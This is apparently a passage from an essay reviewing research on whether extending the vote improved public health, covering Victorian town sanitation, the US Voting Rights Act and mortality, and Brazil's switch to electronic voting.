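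Davenport's work has weakened part of the evidence for this account. Szreter and the historian Graham Mooney had estimated that life expectancy in large towns fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, which suggested that the new councils had let conditions collapse. Davenport found that the estimate relied on burial records from Glasgow and on life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool table used deaths from a single year, and the Manchester table left out the more rural parts of the district. When she used seven years of deaths and whole districts, her estimate of life expectancy around 1840 was about the same as for the 1850s and 1860s.

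Davenport found that more young children died from the 1830s onwards, but this also happened in rural Devon. Child deaths rose in the 1840s in Stockholm too, a city with little economic growth. English shopkeepers can't have caused the rise in Stockholm, but they could still have helped to keep death rates high in English towns until 1870. Davenport's article does not test this because it leaves out sanitary conditions and public health policy.

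### Spending as the vote widened

After 1835, any man who headed a household and paid rates could in principle vote for his council, but only if he had occupied the property and paid the rates for two and a half years and had not recently received poor relief. Men who shared a house often did not count as householders. Many poor tenants paid their rates through their landlord, an arrangement called compounding, and officials in different towns disagreed about whether these tenants could vote.

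As a result, the share of adult men on the council register in 1865 ranged from 11 per cent in one borough to 82 per cent in another, according to *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2008), an early version of an article they published in 2010. Reforms in 1869 and 1878 shortened the qualifying period and confirmed that compounders could vote. The average share rose from 29 per cent in 1852 to 64.5 per cent in 1884. Some women who headed households gained the vote in 1869, but they remained a small part of the electorate.

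In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024), the economist Jonathan Chapman used this variation to test how the franchise affected spending. He matched the yearly accounts of 150 towns between 1867 and 1900 with the share of adult men who could vote. His method controls for lasting differences between towns and for changes that affected all towns in the same year. It also allows for the possibility that extending the franchise raised spending over one range and lowered it over another.

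A wider franchise was associated with higher spending per head on public goods until about half of adult men could vote. Further extensions were associated with lower spending, by up to about 25 per cent of the median, and lower tax receipts, by up to about 15 per cent of the median.

These results are hard to reconcile with Szreter's account of 1869. Half the towns had already reached the peak before the reform, and about three-quarters were at or past it immediately afterwards. Most new working-class voters therefore joined the register in the range where Chapman finds that more voters meant less spending. Birmingham may have followed the course Szreter describes, but it does not seem to have been typical.

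A fast-growing town might need sewers urgently and also have many newcomers who had not lived there long enough to vote. Spending would then be high where few men could vote, even if voting had no effect on spending. Chapman therefore controlled for population growth and crowding, and the pattern remained when he also controlled for local wealth, occupations and past spending.

He also studied the reforms of 1869 to 1878, which Parliament imposed on every town. Using house rents from 1866, he estimated where the reforms had increased the share of poor voters. Taxes and spending afterwards grew more slowly in those towns than in the others. The comparison is fair only if the officials who had kept poor men off the register were not responding to the town's future spending plans. Chapman considers this plausible because the officials who decided on compounders were independent of the town council.

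A later reform gave a similar result. In 1894 Parliament introduced one vote per household and the secret ballot in towns that did not yet have them. Chapman (2018), in *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure*, used difference-in-differences to compare these towns with towns that had democratized earlier. The newly reformed towns spent less on public goods, including water supply, and the effect was strongest where power passed from the middle class to the poor. Because the secret ballot and equal votes were introduced together, Chapman could not separate their effects.

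### Why poor voters might refuse a sewer

If poor families have to pay part of the cost of a sewer, they have less money for food, and Chapman argues that a family short of food may reasonably prefer lower taxes. Many theories of democracy predict instead that poor voters will want more government spending because the rich pay most of the bill. That makes sense for a cash benefit paid only to the poor, but a sewer serves the whole town.

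An invented town of 100 households, each with one potential voter, illustrates how this could produce the pattern he found. A sewer would cost the town £350 a year. The table shows how much the sewer is worth to each household and what each would pay under two ways of sharing the cost.

| Households | Number | Yearly value to each | Tax if everyone pays 2% of income | Tax if landlords pay for poor tenants |
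|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 10 | £14 | £20 | £11 |
| Middle class | 30 | £6 | £3 | £8 |
| Poor | 60 | £0.80 | £1 | £0 |

Suppose everyone pays 2 per cent of their income. If only the wealthy can vote, they reject the sewer because each would pay £20 for something worth £14. If the middle class can vote too, it passes by 30 votes to 10. If the poor can also vote, they join the wealthy in opposing it and it fails by 70 to 30, although it would be worth £368 a year to the town as a whole. Chapman suggests that this alliance against spending could have formed in real towns.

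In the factory model, voting raises w, but the result also depends on k, the value in money that residents place on avoiding sickness. A poor family has little money to give up, so its k can be low even if the parents care as much about their children's health as anyone else. Giving such families the vote makes the council respond to how little they can afford to pay as well as to their sickness. Incomes might then have to rise before the vote could lead the council to build a sewer.

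The vote also gave poor men only limited influence. Councillors were unpaid and met during working hours, and until 1882 candidates had to own a certain amount of property. Poor men could therefore rarely stand for election, and usually had to choose between other people's programmes. Some may have opposed a sewer because they did not trust the council to build it in their streets, though Chapman's accounts cannot show voters' reasons.

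### The opposite result

Aidt, Daunton and Dutta studied up to 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found that spending fell as the franchise widened to about 40 per cent of adult men, then rose as it widened further, and they call this the retrenchment hypothesis. It is almost the reverse of Chapman's pattern. It fits well with Szreter's history, in which the wealthy wanted sanitation, shopkeepers cut spending on it, and working men helped to restore that spending.

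The last column of the table shows how this could happen. Landlords pay the tax on poor tenants' homes, and the middle class bears a heavy share because it owns many of the town's shops and rented houses. The wealthy now want the sewer, so it passes when only they can vote. It fails by 30 to 10 when the middle class can vote too, and passes by 70 to 30 when the poor can as well.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on who really paid the rates. Aidt and colleagues assume in their main model that landlords bore the tax on rented homes, but accept that landlords could eventually pass it on through higher rents. Even then, their model predicts more spending when workers can vote, because it assumes that new voters are also new taxpayers. That assumption doesn't fit the compounders, whose landlords already paid rates for them, so giving these tenants the vote brought in no extra money.

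Chapman repeated the earlier analysis and attributes the different result to his larger and more complete data. He has 4,810 yearly observations, whereas Aidt and colleagues have at most three years of accounts for each borough. Before 1884 the accounts did not separate running costs from construction, so a single year's figure could jump because a town was building a waterworks. Aidt and colleagues got similar results with a method that gives less weight to extreme values, but that method could not fill in the missing years.

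Their 2008 version's description of the unadjusted figures for 21 boroughs in 1871 also contradicts their conclusion. It has boroughs with a middling franchise spending more than those with a narrow or broad one, which is the pattern Chapman found, though this may be a slip in the wording. Chapman's evidence is stronger on the whole, but it would be more secure if someone could show how much of the rates poor tenants actually paid.

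### How many deaths sanitation prevented

How much lower spending harmed health depends on how many lives pipes and sewers saved. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s, but by the 1890s people in Hull lived about three years longer than people in Sunderland. Hull was then spending about £6.60 a head each year on sanitary public goods and Sunderland £3.20, according to Chapman's 2017 draft.

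Chapman's published version (2018) covers towns across England and Wales and measures investment by councils' outstanding loans. When he compared changes within each area, investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900. This estimate could be too low, because councils were more likely to build where many people were dying, which would make sewers look less effective. Chapman tried to correct for this by using the previous decade's investment to predict current investment, and the estimate rose to as much as 60 per cent. The correction works only if the earlier investment had no separate effect on later deaths.

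In *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022) point out that the loans also paid for things like gasworks, markets and trams. They measured sewers and waterworks separately in the 16 largest towns outside London and counted deaths within the areas the councils governed. Sewers explained about 13 per cent of the fall in mortality between 1880 and 1909, and they saved more lives in towns that had also invested in water. In four northern towns, early water investment was linked to fewer infant deaths, but the link was much weaker after 1885.

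The historians Bernard Harris and Andrew Hinde are more sceptical. They found no obvious connection between sanitary loans and falling death rates, and noted that death rates also fell in the countryside. The estimates depend heavily on the data and period used, as they do for water filtration in American cities.

Public control of the water supply did not guarantee a large improvement in health either. Birmingham took over its private waterworks in 1876, while Bristol's remained private into the twentieth century. Between the 1860s and the 1890s, life expectancy rose by three years in central Birmingham and by seven in central Bristol, according to Davenport's figures. The two cities differed in many other ways, but Birmingham's politics clearly did not make its residents healthier than everyone else.

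A rough calculation shows how much the fall in spending that Chapman found might have reduced the decline in deaths. It assumes that a town built a quarter less than it otherwise would have, and that each pound saved the same number of lives. If sanitation explained 30 per cent of the decline in deaths, the town would miss about 7.5 per cent of it. The loss would be about 3 per cent using the estimate for sewers alone and 15 per cent using Chapman's highest figure. A quarter is the largest fall he found, so most towns would have lost less. Nobody has yet shown directly that death rates were higher in the towns where more poor men could vote.

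Even so, the towns are evidence against the claim that giving more people a political voice improves public health. On the best-supported reading, extending the vote from the rich to the middle class increased sanitary spending, and extending it to the poor reduced it. Voters did influence their councils, but that influence helped public health only when the new voters were willing and able to pay for sanitation.

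### Cheap loans and national rules

Central government could lower the cost of a sewer to local voters by subsidising it. Suppose that everyone in the invented town pays in proportion to income and a subsidy cuts the bill by a quarter. Each poor household now pays £0.75 for something worth £0.80 to it, so the sewer passes by 90 votes to 10, even though the same people have the vote as before.

Parliament made sanitary provision compulsory in 1872 and 1875 and offered cheap loans through the Public Works Loan Board. Chapman, in *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales*, reports that the board financed almost half of local health boards' spending on water and sewers between 1872 and 1876. Councils' outstanding loans more than doubled in the decade after the 1875 Act. Both policies began soon after the 1869 voting reform, so the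 timing of the 1870s sanitary boom is weak evidence that new voters caused it.

Compulsion alone achieved little. In 1885, ten years after the second Act, only 40 per cent of towns had loans outstanding for water supply and 64 per cent for sewers. In 1879 the Treasury, worried about local debt, had raised the interest rate on many government loans and limited their size. Towns invested more between 1890 and 1903 than in the previous 15 years, as their average interest rate fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent.

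Interest rates might have fallen most in prosperous towns that were going to build anyway. Chapman therefore compared towns that already owed money to the Public Works Loan Board with towns that did not. Private lenders were wary of towns with these debts because they feared the government would be repaid first, so those towns benefited less when market rates fell. The comparison suggests that cheaper borrowing explained about 13 per cent of sanitary investment between 1887 and 1903, and more in small towns.

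Chapman also estimates that investment in this period reduced infant deaths in the median town by about 5 per cent in a simple comparison, or 20 per cent when he uses differences in borrowing costs. The larger figure is uncertain and loses statistical significance once the comparison accounts for local wealth. Still, the results suggest that some of the improvement could have come sooner if Parliament had kept its loans cheap in the 1880s.

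Parliament's part in sanitary reform was political too, because voters elected Parliament. In 1867 it gave many urban working men a vote in national elections, five years before it made sanitary provision compulsory. Chapman's comparisons between towns cannot show whether these new voters influenced the sanitary laws, because the laws applied everywhere at once. Working men may have helped bring about reform through Parliament while voting against its cost in their own towns.

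## The US Voting Rights Act and mortality

Black Americans in the South who gained the vote through the Voting Rights Act of 1965 could hope for money from state governments, which supplied more than a third of local government revenue there. Poor men who gained the vote in Victorian towns, by contrast, often had to decide whether to raise their own taxes. The Act put some southern states under federal supervision but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups of states.

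### Where the Act applied

The Fifteenth Amendment gave Black men the right to vote in 1870, but southern states soon used poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries to stop most of them from voting. In 1956 only about a quarter of Black adults in the eleven former Confederate states were registered, compared with about 60 per cent of whites, according to *Sixty Years of the Voting Rights Act* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2024). Local registrars decided who passed the literacy tests, so passing had little to do with literacy. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) mentions federal hearings in Alabama in 1958 at which 33 Black people, including ten with college degrees and six with doctorates, complained that they could not register.

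Congress wrote a formula to target the places with the worst voting discrimination without naming them. It covered any state or county that used a literacy test or similar device and had turnout below 50 per cent in the 1964 presidential election. Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and part of North Carolina met both conditions. The Act ended literacy tests there and let the federal government send examiners to register voters. Officials in these places also had to get federal approval before changing any voting rule, a requirement called preclearance.

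Between 1964 and 1968, average Black registration rose from about 34 to 57 per cent in these seven states and from 60 to 71 per cent in the other four southern states. The rise was largest in Mississippi, where fewer than 8 per cent of Black adults were registered just before the Act and more than half were by 1967, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of Cascio and Washington's paper.

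In 1975 Congress extended the Act to protect people who spoke languages other than English. A place now also came under supervision if it offered election materials only in English, its turnout in 1972 was below 50 per cent, and a single language minority made up more than 5 per cent of its voting-age population. This added Texas, Arizona, Alaska and some counties in six other states.

### State money for Black communities

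Cascio and Washington asked whether state politicians sent more money to Black communities once their residents could vote. Because registrars had used the literacy test mainly against Black applicants, ending it should have mattered most in counties with many Black residents. Cascio and Washington therefore measured how much state aid shifted towards those counties between 1957 and 1982. They compared this shift with the one in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had also practised slavery and denied Black people the vote but had no literacy tests when the Act passed.

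Counties in former literacy-test states gained about 5 per cent more state aid per head for each additional ten percentage points of Black residents, beyond any similar shift in the comparison states. For the average county, the gain was 12.4 per cent. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives 16.4 per cent, from a later version of the study. Turnout also rose most in the counties with larger Black shares of the population.

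White politicians made these spending decisions, since the South had no Black governors in this period and few Black legislators. They were responding to Black voters, much as legislators in Miller's study of women's suffrage responded to women before many women held office. George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, was courting Black voters by the early 1970s.

Almost three-quarters of state aid went to schools, so the finding does not yet concern health. It also depends on giving large counties more weight than small ones, and with equal weights the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant. A 2025 study by Raheem Chaudhry compared covered and uncovered states and found that revenue and spending fell in covered counties with many non-white residents. Both results could be right, since a county can receive a larger share of state aid while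 its total budget shrinks. But it remains unclear whether Black southerners got better public services overall.

There is better evidence that the Act raised Black workers' earnings. Aneja and Avenancio-León estimate in *The Effect of Political Power on Labor Market Inequality* that it narrowed the gap between Black and white wages by about 5.5 percentage points between 1950 and 1980. If so, some of the health benefit that Black families got from higher incomes may have come from political voice. A study that controlled for income would then underestimate the vote's effect on health.

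### Black infant deaths and hospital desegregation

Rushovich, Nethery and colleagues (2024), in *1965 US Voting Rights Act Impact on Black and Black Versus White*, used difference-in-differences to compare infant deaths in covered and uncovered counties within the Jim Crow states, which had enforced racial segregation by law. Between 1959–65 and 1966–70, Black infant deaths fell by an average of 11.4 more per county in the covered counties than in the uncovered ones. They estimate that this meant 6,703 fewer deaths, or 17.5 per cent fewer, than expected without the Act, with a wide margin of error from about 1,000 to about 12,300. White infant deaths did not change significantly.

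The speed of this fall is a reason for caution. New voters had to register and vote, and politicians had to pass budgets and spend the money, yet the study's main comparison ends in 1970. State aid for schools could hardly have prevented many infant deaths by then.

Hospital desegregation may have affected mortality faster than the Voting Rights Act. Many southern hospitals had turned Black patients away or kept them in separate, worse wards. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in any programme that received federal money. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, which offered hospitals a great deal of federal money, and hospitals had to integrate to receive it. *Incorporating Measures of Structural Racism into Population Studies of Reproductive Health*, a review of research, says that integration may have reduced infant deaths and that new federal funding for the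 care of mothers and children may also have contributed.

Federal hospital rules applied in both covered and uncovered counties, so comparing the two groups removes any benefit that was equal in both. But the places that had worked hardest to keep Black people from voting may also have been the strictest about keeping them out of hospitals. Desegregation would then have saved more infants in the covered counties, and those lives would be wrongly attributed to voting rights. Rushovich and colleagues adjusted for differences in local health systems, which helps only if their measures captured how thoroughly hospitals had excluded Black patients. The lack of change among white infants can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict gains mainly for Black infants.

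Desegregation is an alternative explanation to the vote, but it was also a product of political voice in the wider sense. Bernini and colleagues write that presidents proposed the civil rights laws under pressure from the civil rights movement and from other countries. Most Black southerners could not vote for the Congress that passed the 1964 Act, but they marched, organised and sued. Neither growth nor medical knowledge explains the timing well, since white infants in the same counties could already use the hospitals. But federal money made the rule effective, and a richer country could afford to offer more of it.

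### Deaths after the 1975 extension

The 1975 extension allows a cleaner test, because the main civil rights and anti-poverty laws were already in place. Coverage also came as a surprise in many places, since the data needed to apply the formula appeared only shortly before the extension took effect. *Political Power and Mortality* (Venkataramani, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) uses every American death certificate from 1970 to 1988 to compare 256 newly covered counties with 1,862 that the Act never covered. It excludes the places covered in 1965.

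The study uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives some uncovered counties more weight than others so that the comparison group matches the earlier trend in the covered counties. Suppose death rates had been falling by 2 per cent a year in the covered counties, by 1 per cent in one set of uncovered counties and by 3 per cent in another. Weighting the two uncovered sets equally produces a comparison group in which death rates were also falling by 2 per cent a year. The method still assumes that, without the Act, the two groups' trends would have continued to match after 1975.

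The table shows the estimated change in death rates relative to the comparison group. Death rates were generally falling in these years, so an increase in the table usually means they fell more slowly than they otherwise would have.

| Age | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | −13% | −6% |
| 5–19 | −6% | +5% (imprecise) |
| 20–49 | −8% | +2% (imprecise) |
| 50 and over, women | −5% | +4% |
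| 50 and over, men | +3% (imprecise) | +3% |

Death rates were lower than expected among young children, both white and non-white, and among non-white older children, younger adults and older women. The largest absolute increase was among white people over 50, at about one additional death per thousand each year. Among white children aged 5 to 19, the increase was entirely among boys, whose death rate was almost 10 per cent higher than expected. This estimate is precise, unlike the one for boys and girls combined.

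The apparent gain for white children under five may have been a gain for Hispanic children. Death certificates at the time did not record Hispanic ethnicity separately, and officials classified many Hispanic people as white. In counties with few members of language minorities, the estimated fall in mortality among white children is less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better-educated white families also moved into the covered counties, and Venkataramani and colleagues calculate that this could explain about a third of the original estimate.

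The results describe the average county, and most of these counties were small. When Venkataramani and colleagues weighted counties by population, the increase among white people over 50 was about half as large, and the changes for both groups aged 5 to 19 almost disappeared. They prefer the unweighted figures because big cities had health problems of their own in these years, such as HIV and homicide. The unweighted figures are reasonable for testing whether the Act had an effect, but estimating how many people lived or died because of it requires the weighted ones.

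Researchers often measure the effect of civil rights laws by the gap between Black and white outcomes, but these results show that this can be misleading. The estimates imply that the gap in death rates among people over 50 shrank by 72 per cent, mostly because of worse outcomes for white people rather than better ones for everyone else.

### Status threat and retaliation

Venkataramani and colleagues attribute the increase in white deaths to status threat, the feeling that one's group is losing standing because another is gaining it. Long-lasting stress can contribute to heart disease and strokes, which account for most of the increase among older white adults. The increase also began in 1976, the first full year of coverage, before new voters could have had much influence on public budgets. Deaths among non-white people, by contrast, fell gradually.

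They attribute the increase among older non-white men to retaliation by some white people, who responded to the new voters by treating these men worse. Backlash did follow the original Act. In 1965 a segregationist organisation in New Orleans announced that it would register more white voters to counteract Black registration. Later research found that more Black people went to prison in places the Act covered.

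Venkataramani and colleagues found that white residents' incomes rose, so falling incomes are not an alternative to this explanation. After 1975, income per head in covered counties with larger non-white populations grew about 6 per cent more than in the comparison group. In the other covered counties, it grew about 4 per cent more. Household incomes rose by about $4,000 for non-white households and $2,000 for white ones. Local public spending rose by about 11 per cent in the counties with larger non-white populations. It seems to have risen slightly in the others, though that estimate is imprecise.

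Migration does not explain the pattern either. In the covered counties, the share of white adults who had finished high school rose, which should have lowered white death rates, and the share of non-white adults who had finished fell. Deaths among older white people rose more in counties with plenty of hospitals than in counties with few, which is evidence against the idea that new non-white patients had crowded white patients out of hospitals.

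Ruling out these causes does not establish that status threat was responsible, and the direct evidence for it is thin. In national surveys, white people in Texas and Arizona became more likely to say that the position of Black Americans had changed a lot, and about 10 percentage points more likely to call themselves Republicans. Neither change is statistically significant under a method suited to so few states. White deaths did rise more in less educated counties, where Venkataramani and colleagues expected the sense of threat to be strongest, but those counties differ in many other ways.

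Most of the covered counties are in Texas and Arizona, and each state came under the Act as a whole. The margins of error are calculated as if counties were largely separate cases, so they are probably too narrow. Other changes in Texas around 1976, such as the oil boom, could also look like effects of the Act. Venkataramani and colleagues found clear increases in deaths among white people aged 5 to 19 and 20 to 49, but after they adjusted for the boom, both increases were smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Accidents cause most deaths at ages 5 to 19 and were more common where the boom was stronger, so they may explain the deaths of white boys better than stress does.

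The evidence for retaliation is weaker still. The estimated increase in deaths among older non-white men barely meets the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance, and it appears only in less educated counties. Deaths from external causes, which include homicide, did not rise among non-white people over 50 as a group. If retaliation killed older men, it was probably through stress, lost work or poor medical care. The study has no data on any of these, and Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how it happened.

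The evidence is stronger for the gains among non-white children and younger adults, because they appear in most versions of the analysis and better incomes and public services can explain them. These gains support the claim that political voice improves the health of the people who gain it. No simple explanation fits the results for white residents, if they hold up, because white residents kept their votes and their incomes rose.

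### The Act in late 2026

Little of the federal supervision described here still exists. In 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the coverage formula by five votes to four, which ended preclearance in the places the formula had covered. Several of the states it had covered then passed stricter voting laws, according to *Court-mandated redistricting and disparities in infant mortality and deaths of despair* (Schnake-Mahl, Anfuso and colleagues, 2025). The ban on literacy tests remains in force nationwide.

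Section 2 of the Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting nationwide, also survives, but in a narrower form. After Congress amended it in 1982, voters could challenge an electoral map for its effects, without proving that anyone had meant to discriminate. On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Louisiana v. Callais* that a map violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. The majority pointed to great progress against discrimination in the South. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power", as NOTUS reported.

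A month later Louisiana adopted a congressional map that removed one of its majority-Black districts (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). In all, six southern states redrew their maps. But Republicans missed their expected gains in four of them in the November elections. The election lawyer Travis Crum attributes this to unusually high Black turnout, and says nobody can know whether that turnout will last (Schoenherr, *WashU Expert*, 2026).

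No published study appears to have measured whether losing these protections changed death rates in formerly covered places. *Voting Restrictions and Increased Odds of Adverse Birth Outcomes in the US* links stricter state voting laws to more premature or underweight babies. *The relationship between voting restrictions and COVID-19 case and mortality rates* finds more cases and deaths in counties with more restrictions, although restrictions were not linked to case rates in counties with large Black populations. States with strict voting laws differ from others in many other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of losing a protection. Schnake-Mahl and colleagues studied new electoral districts in Pennsylvania, but they applied the old and new boundaries to the same deaths and did not try to measure an effect on health.

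Equitable Growth's *Voting rights equal economic progress* suggests that the 2013 ruling may have started to reverse the wage gains Black workers had made under the Act. A similar study of deaths would be possible, since the ruling ended preclearance in every covered county on the same day. It would have to account for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many states expanded it in January 2014, but Texas, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and South Carolina, all formerly covered by preclearance, did not.

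## Electronic voting and infant health in Brazil

In the early 1990s, Brazil's paper ballot required voters to write. This was an obstacle for people who struggled to read and write, although Brazil had no literacy test like those of the American South. Electronic voting machines, introduced in stages, removed the obstacle, and millions more votes counted without any change in the law on who could vote. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), the economist Thomas Fujiwara used the staged introduction to test whether state governments spent more on health care as a result, and whether babies were born healthier.

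### From paper to keypad

To vote for a state legislator on paper, a Brazilian had to write the candidate's name or five-digit number in a box. The ballot could not list the candidates because each state elected its legislature as a single district, so there were too many names. In 1998, São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its state legislature. Voters there also had to choose among 661 candidates for the lower house of Congress, and vote for president, senator and governor. The only guidance was a line of written instructions, but 23 per cent of adults in the 1991 census could not read or write a simple note.

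Officials discarded any vote that was blank or matched no candidate. Goldsmith and Ruthrauff report in *Case Study Report on Brazil Electronic Voting* that almost 40 per cent of votes in the 1994 legislative elections were blank or invalid. Election officials thought many illiterate voters left the ballot blank because taking a long time to fill it in would reveal that they could not write. One member of Congress complained that people committing fraud then filled in the blank ballots.

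The voting machine has a keypad like a telephone's. The voter types a number, and the screen shows the candidate's name, party and photograph. The voter can then confirm or start again. If no candidate has that number, an error message appears. The machine presents one office at a time, so voters can't enter their choice for Congress under the state legislature. They still need to know their candidate's number, but they can copy it from the pocket-sized leaflets that campaigns hand out.

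Accounts differ on why Brazil adopted the machines. Fujiwara says the electoral court wanted faster and cheaper counting, while Goldsmith and Ruthrauff say the main reason was to fight fraud. Officials chose a numeric keypad with illiterate voters in mind, but the head designer later called the fall in uncounted votes a surprise. The machines were therefore unlikely to be part of a wider programme for the poor that might have improved health by itself.

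### The cutoff of 40,500 voters

The manufacturer could not produce enough machines for the whole country in 1998, so the electoral court gave them to the largest municipalities first, down to those with about 40,500 registered voters. The court announced this cutoff in May 1998 but applied it to the 1996 registration figures, so local politicians could not add names to qualify. Four states received machines in every municipality, and Fujiwara left them out of this part of the study. Of the remaining 5,281 municipalities, 307 were above the cutoff.

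The rule allows a regression discontinuity comparison. Municipalities just above and just below the cutoff had similar incomes, literacy and schooling in the 1991 census. Voters in the same state also chose from the same candidates.

In 1998, 78 per cent of the votes cast for state legislators counted just below the cutoff, compared with about 90 per cent just above it. There was no such jump in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. Turnout in 1998 was the same on both sides of the cutoff, so Fujiwara concludes that the machines made more votes count without bringing more people to the polls.

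The gain in valid votes was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with above-median illiteracy and about 9 points in the others. This suggests that less educated people cast most of the additional votes, although the secret ballot makes it impossible to check directly.

It is less clear which parties benefited. Fujiwara found a small shift towards left-wing parties in state elections, but the estimate is smaller and no longer statistically significant when he uses only the municipalities closest to the cutoff. Hidalgo, in *Renovating Democracy*, used the same cutoff and found that the new voters slightly helped right-wing candidates for the national legislature. Health spending could have risen without a shift to the left, since politicians of any party can try to win poor voters by promising clinics.

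### Two states and a change of sign

Municipalities on both sides of the cutoff have the same state government, so comparing them cannot show whether the machines changed state health policy. Fujiwara therefore compared states, which switched to the machines at different times. States where most voters lived in large municipalities switched mostly in 1998, while states where most lived in small ones switched mostly in 2002.

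Suppose 80 per cent of voters in State A and 20 per cent in State B live in municipalities above the cutoff. Suppose also that moving a whole state from paper ballots to voting machines raises health care's share of the state budget by 4 percentage points.

| | Voters switching in 1998 | Rise in health's share after 1998 | Voters switching in 2002 | Rise in health's share after 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
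| State A | 80% | 3.2 points | 20% | 0.8 points |
| State B | 20% | 0.8 points | 80% | 3.2 points |

Health's share rises by 2.4 points more in State A after the first election and by 2.4 points less after the second. Dividing 2.4 by 0.6, the difference between the states in the share of voters switching, gives the full effect of 4 points.

If health's share was also growing by an extra point per term in State A for an unrelated reason, such as an ageing population, State A would gain 3.4 points more than State B after 1998 and 1.4 points less after 2002. Subtracting the second difference (−1.4) from the first (3.4) and halving the result still gives 2.4, because the steady extra growth cancels out. A temporary event that raised health spending in states like A after 1998 and then faded after 2002 would not cancel out.

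The actual budgets follow this pattern. Fujiwara estimates that after 1998, health's share of the budget would have risen by 3.9 points more in a state where everyone switched to machines that year than in a state where nobody did. After 2002, the share would have risen by 2.9 points less in the state that had switched in 1998. Combining the two periods gives an effect of 3.4 points for a full switch. The average share was 9.9 per cent, so this is an increase of about 34 per cent in health spending over eight years. A separate estimate based on spending per head is much larger, about 74 per cent, so the exact size is uncertain.

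The share of state budgets spent on health rose from 7.9 per cent in the 1995–98 term to 12.3 per cent in 2003–06. The voting machines would account for about three-quarters of that rise. Poor voters in Victorian towns had often preferred lower taxes to sewers, but Brazilian states seem to have raised health spending without spending more overall. The clearest cut was to "administration and planning", which covers mostly government overheads but may also include useful programmes, so Fujiwara cannot say whether the shift made people better off overall.

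He also looked for the same reversal where the machines should not have caused one. The share of voters in large municipalities did not predict changes in state health spending in earlier or later terms, when the voting method stayed the same. Municipal governments hold elections in different years from the states, and their health spending showed no reversal either. If people everywhere had begun to demand more health care, municipal governments should have responded too. Still, Brazil has only 27 states, and a temporary shock with exactly this timing remains possible.

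### Mothers with and without primary schooling

Fujiwara also studied birth records to see whether the extra spending improved health. The records give each mother's education, her number of prenatal visits and whether her baby weighed less than 2,500 grams, a common sign of poor health at birth. His study does not measure infant deaths.

Among mothers who had not completed primary school, a full switch to voting machines raised the share with at least seven prenatal visits by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 36 per cent. The share of their babies with low birthweight fell by about 0.5 points, from an average of 7.7 per cent. Among mothers who had completed primary school, neither measure clearly changed.

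If general economic growth had caused the improvement, better-educated mothers should have benefited as well, because their families could have spent some of their extra income on food or private doctors. A larger public health budget would help mainly the less educated, because most people with private health care had more income and schooling. The economic data are also consistent with the health spending explanation, since neither state output nor poverty rates followed the reversal seen in health spending.

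The contrast between the two groups of mothers is less certain than it appears, because Fujiwara does not report a test of whether the effects on them differ. For birthweight, the margin of error for better-educated mothers is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one estimated for less educated mothers. The estimate for prenatal visits is also imprecise in his basic comparison. It becomes precise when he adjusts for population, output, poverty and inequality, but falls by half when he removes the four states that received machines everywhere.

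Incomes could also have risen only among the poor. In *Who Benefits from an Increase in Enfranchisement?*, Lagaras, Schneider and Tsoutsoura compared workers in municipalities near the cutoff and found that the machines raised illiterate workers' earnings by about 7 per cent. Highly skilled workers' earnings fell by nearly 3 per cent relative to other workers'. Some of the babies may therefore have been healthier because their parents earned more. But in that case the votes would have caused the higher income, as with Black workers' wages after the Voting Rights Act.

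Not all of that income came from better government. The number of temporary municipal workers more than doubled, and Lagaras and colleagues see signs that politicians gave jobs to unqualified supporters. Hiring also rose in public education, but educational results did not improve.

The Family Health Programme, which sends teams including a doctor to small communities, is probably one way that votes affected birthweight. State legislators can direct money for these teams to the places where their voters live. During the 2002 budget process, São Paulo's 94 legislators proposed 107 amendments that mentioned the programme. Across Brazil, pregnant women's visits to its staff rose 4.5-fold in the eight years after electronic voting machines first appeared in state elections. Fujiwara lacked the yearly state data to test how much of this increase the machines caused.

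The effects usually appeared in the first year after an election. This is surprisingly fast, because the legislators elected in October 1998 took office in January 1999, after that year's federal budget had been decided. State legislators could still ask the state government directly for health money, and Fujiwara cites anecdotal evidence that a clinic can be providing services less than a year after a request.

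### Easier voting and honest counting

Besides making voting easier, the machines made it harder to cheat in the count. Counting paper ballots took weeks, and counters allied with a candidate could move votes from one candidate to another. In 1994 the electoral authorities in Rio de Janeiro annulled the legislative elections after investigators uncovered such a scheme. A politician who can add votes during the count has less need to win them by funding clinics. More honest counting could therefore have raised health spending even if the number of poor people casting valid ballots had not risen.

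Fujiwara found little evidence that fraud explained the rise in valid votes. Fraud may have mattered more for who won. In states that a conservative party had long dominated, Hidalgo found a swing of roughly 20 percentage points against the local political machine's candidates, which he attributes to reduced fraud.

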